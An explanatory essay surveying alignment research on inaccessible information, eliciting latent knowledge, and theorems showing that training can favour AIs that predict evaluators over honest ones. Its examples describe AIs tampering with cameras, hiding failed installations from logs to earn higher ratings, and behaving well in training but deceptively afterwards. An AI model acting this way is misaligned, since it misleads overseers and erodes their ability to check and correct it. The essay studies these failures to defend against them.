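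The commenter thought the main difficulty was that the average is itself inaccessible, though less so than a person's true values. It depends on how well a person *could* do at goals they will never pursue, which no one can observe. Someone who replied agreed that access to the average would be progress, but said it would leave out things such as safety and the integrity of people's deliberation. For example, an AI that valued AI safety research only for its usefulness to the goals in $\mathcal{D}$ would work on the version of safety that served those goals. The proposal gives a clearer target than "flourishing" but doesn't explain how to train an AI to pursue it.

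### How far scientists rely on AI work they have not checked

The competitive argument assumes that people will be under pressure to act on AI output before they can check it. In an interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. The operators can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up many things the AI could do for them. Christiano thought competition made refusing so hard, because people can't go slowly when their competitors don't.

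Science is a good place to look for this pressure because researchers compete and have strong norms about checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, but they also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly half of the surveyed scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation.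 Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, likewise treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders and policymakers.

A growing backlog means that ideas are arriving faster than scientists can test them. It also suggests that many scientists are sensibly waiting for a test before they rely on an idea. The danger comes if waiting puts scientists at a disadvantage, and there is some reason to think it does. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that "publish or perish" incentives reward speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigor or understanding. They cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, although only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

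*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. Scientists can also test a calculation or run an experiment without mentioning it to the chatbot, so they did not necessarily accept the other two-thirds unchecked. Some follow-ups are not checks, because they only ask for better wording.

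Both usage studies come largely from employees of companies that sell the products, and neither measured what happens to scientists who refuse to rely on unchecked output. The hypotheses in the backlog are also mostly accessible in the 2020 sense, since somebody could test them with enough time and money. So the 2026 evidence supports a modest version of the competitive argument, in which AI can produce work faster than people check it and some of its users have incentives to hurry. It doesn't show that people are losing to systems that use facts nobody can check.

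In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says he expects the gap to widen. A person who deploys an AI system now often has to understand the field it will work in, but he predicts that AI will take over that work too. Together with the systems' speed, numbers and deep expertise, this could make the world hard for people to follow.

### Which goals an AI could plan for

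Christiano's last condition is that some AI can use hidden facts to pursue an ambitious long-term goal that conflicts with what people want. If every AI were as limited as its owners, hidden information would hold everyone back equally. Such an AI doesn't need the "last mile" of turning its internal representations into words. A model that schedules a factory's work can keep heavy jobs away from a cracked bearing even if it can't output "this bearing is damaged". Similarly, a planner can use what it has learned about politics or technology without explaining it.

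The AI does need a goal that extends far into the future, and Christiano suggests two ways it might get one. A model trained to maximize its total reward over the next 50 minutes might generalize to maximizing it over the next 50 years. Or the model might generalize less directly and pursue some quantity that is natural in its own representation of the world, even if developers never chose that quantity or had a name for it.

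For things to go well, an AI has to be able to aim at human flourishing in particular. But as Christiano puts it, "danger just requires anything to be accessible", provided that the goal benefits from accumulating influence. Many long-term goals do, because money and power help achieve them.

Some invented numbers show how strong the asymmetry could be. Suppose there are 500 possible long-term goals of this kind, and each has a 1% chance of emerging from training in a form an AI can plan for. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one emerges is

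$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

while the probability for flourishing, if it has the same chance as the others, is still 1%.

That calculation depends heavily on treating the goals as independent. If models can't plan over long periods at all, all 500 goals fail for the same reason, and their number doesn't matter. Christiano considers this lack of ability the best reason to expect models not to plan intelligently over long horizons. He thinks that once models have the relevant machinery, they will probably use it somehow, even in situations far from their training. That is plausible, but they might use it in many incoherent ways rather than to pursue one goal steadily. The asymmetry shows that a dangerous goal could be easier to produce by accident than a good one is to produce on purpose, but it doesn't establish how likely either is.

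Christiano deferred the questions of whether anybody would build such systems, deliberately or by accident, and how bad the result would be. He claimed that if all three conditions hold, the problem is real and only its size is in doubt.

### Whether access to the information would be enough

Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the argument might come down to the more familiar problem of *intent alignment*, which means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. Shah found it reasonably likely that the reasoning of AI systems would transfer to untestable questions as well as human reasoning seems to. If so, an AI could work out what is good for people as well as it could work out what produces paperclips, and the main risk would be that it applied its reasoning to a different goal from theirs.

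Shah's point weakens the claim that facts about flourishing are especially hard for an AI to work out, but it does less to weaken the worry about training. Developers still have to produce an AI that is trying to help. An AI that only pursues a good score may score just as well, so whether an AI is trying to help may itself be inaccessible information. The two descriptions of the problem are then largely the same. Solving intent alignment would give people an AI willing to use its hidden knowledge for them, and access to that knowledge would help them tell whether they had solved it.

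A reviewer in *Reviews 2020*, a collection on the AI Alignment Forum, doubted that unlocking hidden information would remove the disadvantage, though Christiano seemed to the reviewer to believe it would. An AI that wants paperclips reasons directly about how to make them, using all the information it has. Some safety proposals have an AI reason about people's goals indirectly, by asking what a human would conclude after long thought or what would convince a human judge. This indirect reasoning reduces the AI's performance somewhat, even if the AI never exploits a flaw in these substitutes for people's goals. The reviewer thought that safety and performance probably trade off against each other inherently, so that any method of unlocking the information would either create a new weakness for an attacker to exploit or slow the system down in some other way.

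The reviewer did not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and Christiano's argument doesn't require it. But if it does exist, its size matters a great deal. The reviewer hoped for a period in which people have superhuman AI that serves them and nobody has yet deployed a comparably powerful AI that doesn't, so that they can use the time to build defenses. That hope is more realistic if the penalty is small, because people could run the safer systems without quickly falling behind.

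## How the problem differs from eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Christiano turned from describing inaccessible information to looking for ways to train a model to report it. In one post that year, he called the contest between answering honestly and predicting what a human would answer a special case of inaccessible information. In December the Alignment Research Center published a report by Christiano and colleagues that posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce equally good video, so the researchers want the model to report what it has inferred about the diamond itself.

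ELK also draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group. Researchers there had spent years on how to match an AI's concepts to human ones, a problem they called ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues credited this work and considered calling their own problem "narrow ontology identification".

Under Christiano's original definition of inaccessible information, ELK and the 2020 problem overlap, but neither contains the other. People can easily mistake ELK for a new name for the 2020 problem, especially if they use the looser definition in *Introduction to inaccessible information*.

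### What people can check and what a model knows

Damage in a bearing is inaccessible in the 2020 sense if neither checking nor transfer reveals it. The same damage falls under ELK only if the model knows about it.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. Instead, they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew better than its answer. Applied to a model that calls a cracked bearing "sound", the main signs are:

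- The question is plainly about something in the world, and "sound" and "cracked" are very different answers.
- Cracks have observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the word "cracked", and answers correctly when inspectors can tell.
- Some feature of the model's internal computation reliably goes along with cracks, and the model predicts breakdowns better because of it.
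- Because of that same feature, the model's prediction for this bearing fits a cracked bearing much better than it would fit a sound one.

The last two signs are important because they rule out coincidences. A large network has so many internal numbers that some will correlate with cracks by chance. Such a correlation doesn't count as knowledge here, because it plays no part in the model's success.

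The list doesn't settle every case, and the authors accept that people may end up arguing about what a model "really knew". They think this question can wait, because every training method they had considered fails even in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. Anyone who tests a real network has to face it sooner, because a wrong answer might show only that the model didn't know the right one. The experimenter needs separate evidence that it did.

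### A diagnosis and a task

Christiano's 2020 essay explains why there may be a danger and sketches some possible responses, but it doesn't define what would count as a solution. The 2021 report does. It starts with the model that developers would build if they didn't care about honesty, which the authors call the unaligned benchmark. This model has an architecture $M$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and trained weights $\theta^*$. Someone who wants to solve ELK has to supply a modified model $M^+$ that can also answer a question $Q$ in ordinary language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The trained model must then meet three conditions:

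- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, it does its original job about as well, so $\mathcal{L}(M^+) \approx \mathcal{L}(M_{\theta^*})$.
- When somebody asks $Q$, it doesn't give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously knows is worse than some other answer $A'$.

The limits on cost and performance make the competitive argument part of the problem statement. A method that produced honest answers at ten times the training cost would fail, because a rival could save money by training without it. The condition on answers is weaker than requiring them to be true. If the vibration recordings mislead the model about a bearing, it can give a wrong answer and still meet the condition.

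The researchers test proposals with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which that method would produce a model that gives bad answers. The situation includes how the model works internally and how people label the data, and it has to be possible but needn't be likely. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. The builder aims for a method for which nobody can find a counterexample after trying hard.

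This lets researchers reject many ideas on paper without training anything. But a method can fail the game even if it would work on every network anyone will actually build, and it can pass with a flaw that nobody has thought of. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that survived all the counterexamples the center had published. When the report came out, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

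### Straightforward questions

ELK leaves out questions like which plan would put people "in an actually good position next year", which mattered a great deal in the 2020 argument. The Alignment Research Center describes the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Such questions include whether a bearing is cracked, but not whether a factory is in a good position.

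A straightforward question can be impossible for people to check. One of the center's hard cases is tampering so thorough that no later action would reveal it, because somebody has disconnected the cameras and controls from the world and attached them to a convincing simulation. Whether the cameras show the real room is a simple question with a definite answer, even though people in that situation couldn't check it.

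Some questions that look ambiguous have a part with a clear answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine that somebody replaces a chair with a lookalike, one tiny piece at a time, over a minute. People could argue about whether it is still the same chair, and the model doesn't have to settle that. But if the model answers that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, that answer is unambiguously wrong.

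The narrow scope also excludes facts for which people have no concept. The nanobots causing Alice's cough may well be inaccessible information, but a complete solution to narrow ELK could leave them unreported because nobody would know how to ask about them. According to *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Christiano thinks such gaps may be harmless as long as people can find out about the consequences. For example, people can ask whether Alice is dying without having the concept of a nanobot.

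### Ontology mismatch

In 2020, the main obstacle Christiano identified was the instrumental policy. The 2021 report keeps this obstacle and adds ontology mismatch. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

An appendix to the report gives a precise example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and all other cells are dead. Suppose an AI has learned these rules and represents its world cell by cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They have noticed that a group of five sometimes drifts diagonally, and they think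 of it as an object, which they call a D. The AI's description of the world has no entry for a D, and the people don't know the rules that govern the cells.

Now someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. Let $w$ be a complete history of all the cells, and $P(w)$ the probability the AI gives that history after its observations. The intended policy adds up the probability of every history in which the right pattern of cells is there:

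$$\text{intended answer} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\mathbf{1}[\,w \text{ has the cell pattern of a D there}\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The instrumental policy works out what people would see in each history, written $O(w)$, and then what they would conclude from it:

$$\text{instrumental answer} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,P_H(\text{D there} \mid O(w))$$

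Here $P_H$ is the probability that a person would give after seeing the block counts. As long as the counts are a good guide, the two answers are nearly the same. They differ when some other arrangement of cells produces the counts that people associate with a D.

To give the intended answer, a model has to store the exact cell pattern for every kind of object people talk about. A D takes very little space to describe, but an object made of a million cells needs a description about a million cells long. To give the instrumental answer, the model needs people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, which grow more slowly than the cell patterns as objects get larger. So for large enough objects, honest translation can be more complicated than the instrumental policy, and a learning process biased toward simple solutions may not find it.

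Real mismatches may not look much like this. Christiano and colleagues doubted that an AI would differ from people mainly in its understanding of basic physics. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which a model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and may not have short explanations. They were also very unsure how much the mismatch matters, and wrote that it could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

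*Natural Latents* (2025) has since provided some encouraging theory. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but may use different hidden variables. It proves conditions under which one agent's variables must be functions of the other's, and this guarantee survives small violations of those conditions. It also notes that current neural networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret. If the concepts people care about meet the conditions, a translation exists. But training might still produce the instrumental policy, as it might in the Game of Life example, where a translation also exists.

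### Which facts ELK can reach

The factory shows how the two problems overlap.

| | Accessible | Inaccessible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model knows** | A machine will break tomorrow. The factory sees by evening whether the prediction was right. | A crack is too fine for inspectors to find, but it changes the vibration. The model uses it to predict breakdowns and doesn't report it. |
| **The model doesn't know** | A crack hasn't changed the vibration, but an inspector would see it if the factory opened the bearing. | A crack is too fine for inspectors to find, and it has left no trace in any data the model received. |

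ELK addresses only the fine crack, which the model knows about but inspectors can't find. The factory can already train the model to predict breakdowns and send an inspector to look for a visible crack. Solving ELK would make the fine crack accessible by transfer, because a model trained on questions people can check would also report that crack correctly. Transfer depends on which model is simplest, so a solution probably has to change which models training tends to produce, as well as the questions people ask.

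No method of elicitation can recover the crack that left no trace. Let $D$ stand for the presence of such a crack and $X$ for all the data the model has received. "No trace" means that the data are the same whether or not the crack is there, apart from chance differences, so

$$P(D \mid X) = P(D)$$

If 2% of bearings have cracks of this kind, the best possible estimate from $X$ is 2% for every bearing. Even an honest model could do no better than report that 2%, and the factory would need a new instrument, such as an ultrasound scanner, to learn more.

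A model can also fail to know a fact that its data do contain. The recordings might include a faint sign of a crack that the model never learned to detect. Christiano and colleagues mention the extreme case of an encrypted message, where recovering the original text would take far too much computation. Elicitation doesn't help here either, because the model hasn't worked out the answer, though a more capable model might.

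The restriction to known facts matters less for the competitive argument than it may seem to, because an AI can't gain an advantage over people by planning around a crack it doesn't know about. However, a solution to ELK only gives people access to what their own AI knows, and a rival's AI may know things that theirs doesn't.

### Whether narrow questions could be enough

Narrow ELK excludes questions such as "How good is our position really?" In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues argue that there is a good chance people could deploy powerful AI safely without asking such questions directly.

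Their argument starts from the claim that when a future looks good on camera, people most need to know whether it looks good for the ordinary reason, which is that people are safe and healthy and the cameras are working. There are many other possible reasons. The camera might be filming a screen, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The AI only has to report that the ordinary explanation is false. It doesn't have to explain the trick, which people may not be able to understand anyway.

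Suppose Bob says that Paris is the capital of France. People assume that he learned this at some point and remembers it. If a device in his brain is producing the answer in place of his memory, that explanation is unambiguously false, and a solution to narrow ELK should reveal it. But suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and a device nudges his neurons so that he says "seven". Nobody had an explanation for the seven beyond chance, so "chance" would be an acceptable answer from the AI under narrow ELK.

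The next step is to get from these modest facts to a judgment about long-term plans. A person doesn't ask the AI how good a plan's consequences are. Instead, the person compares possible versions of themselves 24 hours from now and chooses one to trust with further decisions. If the AI locks the door tonight, tomorrow's version is safe and has eaten. If it doesn't, tomorrow's version might have missed a meal, which is a reason to prefer the first. The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, and so on:

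$$H_0 \rightarrow H_1 \rightarrow H_2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow H_n$$

The AI predicts each of these choices and, finally, which plan $H_n$ would prefer. Each person in the chain only has to judge a short period using facts they understand. Questions about the far future go to somebody who has had much longer to think about them.

The authors argue that the AI doesn't need to predict in detail the opinions of people at the far end of this chain, which may seem an absurd thing to expect of it. It can work out that those people will want to be alive, free to think, and to have resources, so it can protect people and acquire resources for them in the meantime. This is strategy-stealing again, and it depends on the same assumptions, in particular that it is fairly easy to keep people safe while the AI competes on their behalf, and that people are content to put off the hard questions.

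Small errors could also build up along the chain. If each step had a 0.1% chance of permanently spoiling the person's judgment, only about 37% of chains would still be sound after 1,000 steps, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* answers that people already run this risk without AI, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. They do, but those errors are mostly accidents, whereas an AI that earns approval from the people at the end of the chain has a reason to cause errors that suit it.

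The paper illustrates this danger with someone who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips. No single day afterward looks wrong, but five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Since the viewer doesn't understand how the advertisement affected them, its influence looks like chance, like Bob's seven, and narrow ELK doesn't flag it.

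Their tentative remedy is to compare many futures. The viewer could have seen any of many advertisements, and beforehand had no reason to prefer one to another. If almost all the other versions of the viewer think a world full of paperclips would be bad, we can suspect that the one who wants it was manipulated, even if nobody can say how. This requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened, and they don't know whether a solution to ELK would make that possible.

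Comparing futures can also give the wrong result. In the paper's example, people can think clearly only in roughly the air they evolved to breathe, and most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. Across all possible atmospheres, sane people would then be the exception. The paper proposes giving more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to, so the AI has to judge which conditions are similar enough.

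If these repairs fail, people will need a more ambitious kind of ELK that reveals whether something is influencing their decisions in a way they would reject if they understood it. Christiano and colleagues think the approaches in their report probably can't do this. People could solve narrow ELK completely and use it to find every cracked bearing and faked video, but still not know whether somebody had manipulated their view of how well things were going.

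Even if the argument for narrow questions succeeds, someone still has to build an AI that acts on the answers. The authors would use the answers to score possible futures and then train an AI on the scores. They acknowledge that this AI might behave well during training and catastrophically afterwards, for example because it is deceptively aligned. They hope that techniques for solving ELK would also help with this, since both problems require training to favor an honest policy over another policy with the same loss.

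## What has been proved about rewarding honest answers

Christiano and colleagues argued from examples that a model can earn the same score by reporting what it knows or by predicting what its evaluators will accept. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned part of that argument into theorems, which required precise definitions of what an AI believes, what its developers can see, and what counts as an honest answer.

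### A weather reporter as a diagram

Their main example is an AI that receives a weather report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Some questions are about the measurements, and others are about things the report leaves out, such as whether the sun was shining.

Friedl and colleagues draw this situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one ordinary variable to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow into a decision means that the AI has that information when it decides. A "utility" variable represents the AI's score. If $Y$ is the sunshine, $M_1$ to $M_3$ are the measurements, $D$ is the AI's answer and $U$ is its score, the arrows include

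$$Y \rightarrow M_i \rightarrow D \rightarrow U \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_i \rightarrow U$$

Sunshine affects the temperature, the AI reads the temperature and answers, and the developers score the answer against the report. There is no arrow from $Y$ to $U$, because the developers never see whether the sun shone.

A variable is *observable* to a decision-maker if an arrow runs directly from it to their decision. Every other variable is *latent* for that person or AI. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. An AI can also know more than people who have the same data. For example, a drone's operator may receive the same laser scans as the drone's AI but be unable to make out shapes in them.

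The theorems use three more definitions:

- An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable.
- An answer $y$ is *honest* if the AI considers no other value more likely. With $P_A$ for the AI's own probabilities and $o$ for what it observes, this means $P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$ for every alternative $\hat{y}$.
- An AI is *robustly capable* if it gets the best achievable expected score, even after the environment changes.

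For example, an AI that assigns probabilities of 60% to sunshine, 20% to rain and 20% to fog is honest if it answers that the sun was shining, even if it wasn't. Now suppose the wind gauge jams and always reports no wind, while the developers score answers against a second weather station. A robustly capable AI that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

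### When honest answers are also true

Developers can't reward honesty directly because they can't see an AI's beliefs, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues therefore ask when honest answers and true answers are the same.

One example uses a football referee to show two ways an honest answer can differ from the truth. A referee who trusts assistants who are right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly make a wrong call because the assistants were wrong. Nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has assistants who are always right, but wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. This referee also makes honest mistakes, but only because of a bad model of the world.

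Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. If an AI's observations settle the answer, and the AI is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which connects an AI's performance to the accuracy of its beliefs. Suppose an AI's expected score is always within a small amount $\delta$ of the best possible, even when the environment changes. Then its probabilities are also close to the true ones, and for the correct answer $y^*$

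$$P_A(Y = y^* \mid o) \ge 1 - C\delta$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment. Once $C\delta$ is below one half, the AI gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other.

The condition on the observations is strict. Friedl and colleagues first describe it as being "in a position to correctly guess", but a lemma in their appendix shows that the observations must give one answer a probability of 1. A weather report, for example, will rarely provide that certainty about whether the sun was shining.

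Rewarding correct answers can encourage honesty even without this condition. Suppose a perfect video review checks every call and the referee earns a point for each correct one. The referee does best by always reporting the more likely answer, even though some calls will be wrong. This works only if the review is accurate.

### Evaluators who make mistakes

Friedl and colleagues then add a variable $E$ to the diagram for the answer the evaluator believes is right. The AI scores 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. In their example, an AI judges whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels.

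The engineer makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the AI observes, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \ne \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o)$$

Suppose an AI is certain from a program's code that it has a subtle timing bug, and engineers notice such bugs 30% of the time. If the AI scores 1 for matching the engineers' verdict and 0 otherwise, the answer "incorrect" has an expected score of 0.3 and "correct" has 0.7, so the AI scores better by giving the false answer. If engineers notice the bug 60% of the time, "incorrect" scores better, even though they still miss it 40% of the time. The engineers' errors change which single answer is best only when they are common enough to make the wrong verdict the most likely one.

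Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI follows the instrumental policy, which Friedl and colleagues call the "evaluation simulator". Most of the proof is Christiano's argument about BAD, which is that when the evaluator is wrong, an AI gets the best score by giving the same wrong answer.

The proof must also show that the AI doesn't believe that answer. An AI that missed the timing bug, as the engineer does, would be honest in calling the code correct. To show this, the proof uses the result behind Theorem 4.1, which requires the AI's observations to be enough to determine the truth. The definition of a learnable mistake doesn't include that requirement, so the theorem is most secure for cases like the timing bug, where the AI has enough information to be certain. The theorem also counts an AI as dishonest if even one of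 its answers is dishonest, so it doesn't show how often such an AI would mislead anyone.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Suppose the developers train the AI only on simple programs, which the engineer always labels correctly. After training, the AI judges programs with deliberately planted bugs that are too subtle for the engineer to find. As with the correctly labeled bearings, the intended and instrumental policies score equally well in training but give different answers about the new programs.

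Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no learnable mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere, and that the training strategy is "indifferent" between AIs that are robustly capable on the training questions. Under those conditions, training may produce the instrumental policy.

The proof constructs an AI that tries to match the evaluator in every situation. Because of the tie, this AI gets the best possible score in training, so a training strategy that might produce any top-scoring AI might produce this one. On the difficult programs it remains just as capable but uses its abilities to predict the engineer. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

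Economists have long had ways to reward people for revealing what they know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the item every time. Friedl and colleagues point out that a solution to ELK has to make an AI honest even when nobody will reward the answer, so what the AI learned from rewards in training has to carry over to later questions.

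### What remains possible

Despite the word "impossibility" in the paper's title, Theorem 5.2 shows only that developers can't be certain of getting an honest AI under the stated conditions. It doesn't give the probability of getting a dishonest one.

The result also depends heavily on the premise of indifference. In the appendix, training is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. Given this premise, the theorem also requires only that an AI following the instrumental policy be among those with the best score. The paper's abstract omits the premise and makes a broader claim than the theorem establishes, stating that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behavior can guarantee honesty.

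The theorem doesn't rule out a learning process that favors honest answers over equally good dishonest ones. If developers could show that an architecture or training algorithm has this bias, training would no longer be indifferent between the two kinds of answer, and the theorem wouldn't apply. If the bias exists but nobody can demonstrate it, the theorem does apply, but the AI may still turn out honest.

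Friedl and colleagues suggest interpreting a model's internal activity so that feedback can depend on more than its answers. Two AIs that always give the same answers could then receive different scores because they compute those answers differently. For this to work, developers have to identify the AI's beliefs correctly, which the paper doesn't show how to do.

Developers can also try to remove the evaluator's errors, because Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes a learnable mistake in some situation outside training. Better instruments can reduce the number of such situations, as Galle's telescope did for Neptune, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

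Their framework simplifies the problem in several ways:

- The AI and its developers use the same variables and the same names for them, which excludes ontology mismatch.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the AI answers with a single value, so it can't express uncertainty.
- The AI is never wrong about what it observes, and it makes the best use of its model of the world.
- The evaluator honestly gives a best guess based on a correct model of the world, and can be wrong only through seeing too little.
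- For Theorems 4.1 and 5.1, the best policy has to depend on what the environment is like, and the AI's answer can't change anything else that affects its score. Even then, these theorems hold for "almost all" environments rather than every one.

Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier. A real evaluator may have false beliefs about how the world works, and a real AI may use concepts that people lack. The risk in Theorem 5.2 exists even without these difficulties, so adding them is unlikely to remove it. But Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 assume that an answer changes nothing else, so they don't cover some important cases, including an AI that can tamper with the camera its evaluator relies on.

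### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An earlier set of theorems deals with AIs that act rather than answer questions. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare two records of an AI's behavior and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the AI to get high scores from it.

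Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$. The standard theory assumes that people see everything and prefer $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If $\beta$ is 1 and $s$ is worth two points more than $s'$, people prefer $s$ about 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, the reward model can work backward from these percentages to the differences in value, and those are all it needs to find the best policy.

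Lang and colleagues change one assumption: people see only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. They form a belief $B$ about what happened and judge the sequence by its average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

If what happened fully determines the observation, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. It therefore trains the AI to maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average apparent value of its behavior, rather than $J$, the average true value.

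People can overestimate or underestimate a sequence. Let $E^+$ be a policy's average overestimation and $E^-$ its average underestimation, both counted as positive numbers. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that $E^+$ is higher and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher. The AI looks better, and people overestimate it more.
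- *Overjustification* means that $E^-$ is lower and $J$ is lower. The AI gives people a more accurate picture of its good work, but does less good overall.

One example of overjustification is a student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem concerns cases in which the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The policy that RLHF selects must then show at least one of the two failures. The proof needs only a short identity:

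$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so apparent value minus true value is larger for the selected policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. The theorem classifies what can go wrong, but doesn't show how often RLHF picks the wrong policy.

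### Hiding a failed installation

One of their examples shows how each failure arises. An AI has earned 1 point by installing a graphics card driver. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, software for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 points, and a failure that appears in the log subtracts 5. The AI can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If it does, a failure subtracts 6 points, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

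The user sees only the log. If it mentions the driver and nothing else, either the AI stopped after installing the driver or it hid a failed attempt. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the user considers the two explanations equally likely. A log that mentions only the driver then has an apparent value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 6) = -2$. Hiding errors has a true value of

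$$J = 0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 3$$

but an apparent value of

$$J_{\text{obs}} = 0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$$

The table compares this with a case in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and a user who sees such a log is 90% sure that the installation failed.

| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
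| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to install CUDA openly, but RLHF selects hiding errors because it looks better, which is deceptive inflation. In the second case, the AI should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But stopping looks terrible to a suspicious user, so RLHF selects an open attempt anyway. This is overjustification, because the AI accepts a loss to show that it isn't hiding anything.

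With these rewards, hiding errors looks better to the user than logging them until the user's suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%). Even a fairly suspicious user rewards a log that shows no errors, because it might mean that nothing went wrong, whereas a visible failure is certain to be bad. Lang and colleagues trained small policies on the choices of a simulated user, and the policies switched from hiding errors to logging them at the threshold the theory predicted.

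The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the user knows exactly which policy the AI follows and reasons perfectly about the environment. A user who knows that the AI always tries to install CUDA and hides errors will know that a blank log means the installation failed. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the user would have to know in advance how the AI behaves.

Lang and colleagues also consider whether telling the learning algorithm what the user sees and believes would solve the problem. It doesn't in the first case above, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI discards errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the user's choices which kind of success is better. If the user considers the two equally likely, a reward model could add 100 points to success when the AI discards errors and subtract 100 from success when it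 doesn't, without changing any predicted choice. In general, the feedback can't rule out a change to the values if, for each observation, the change averages to zero under the user's beliefs.

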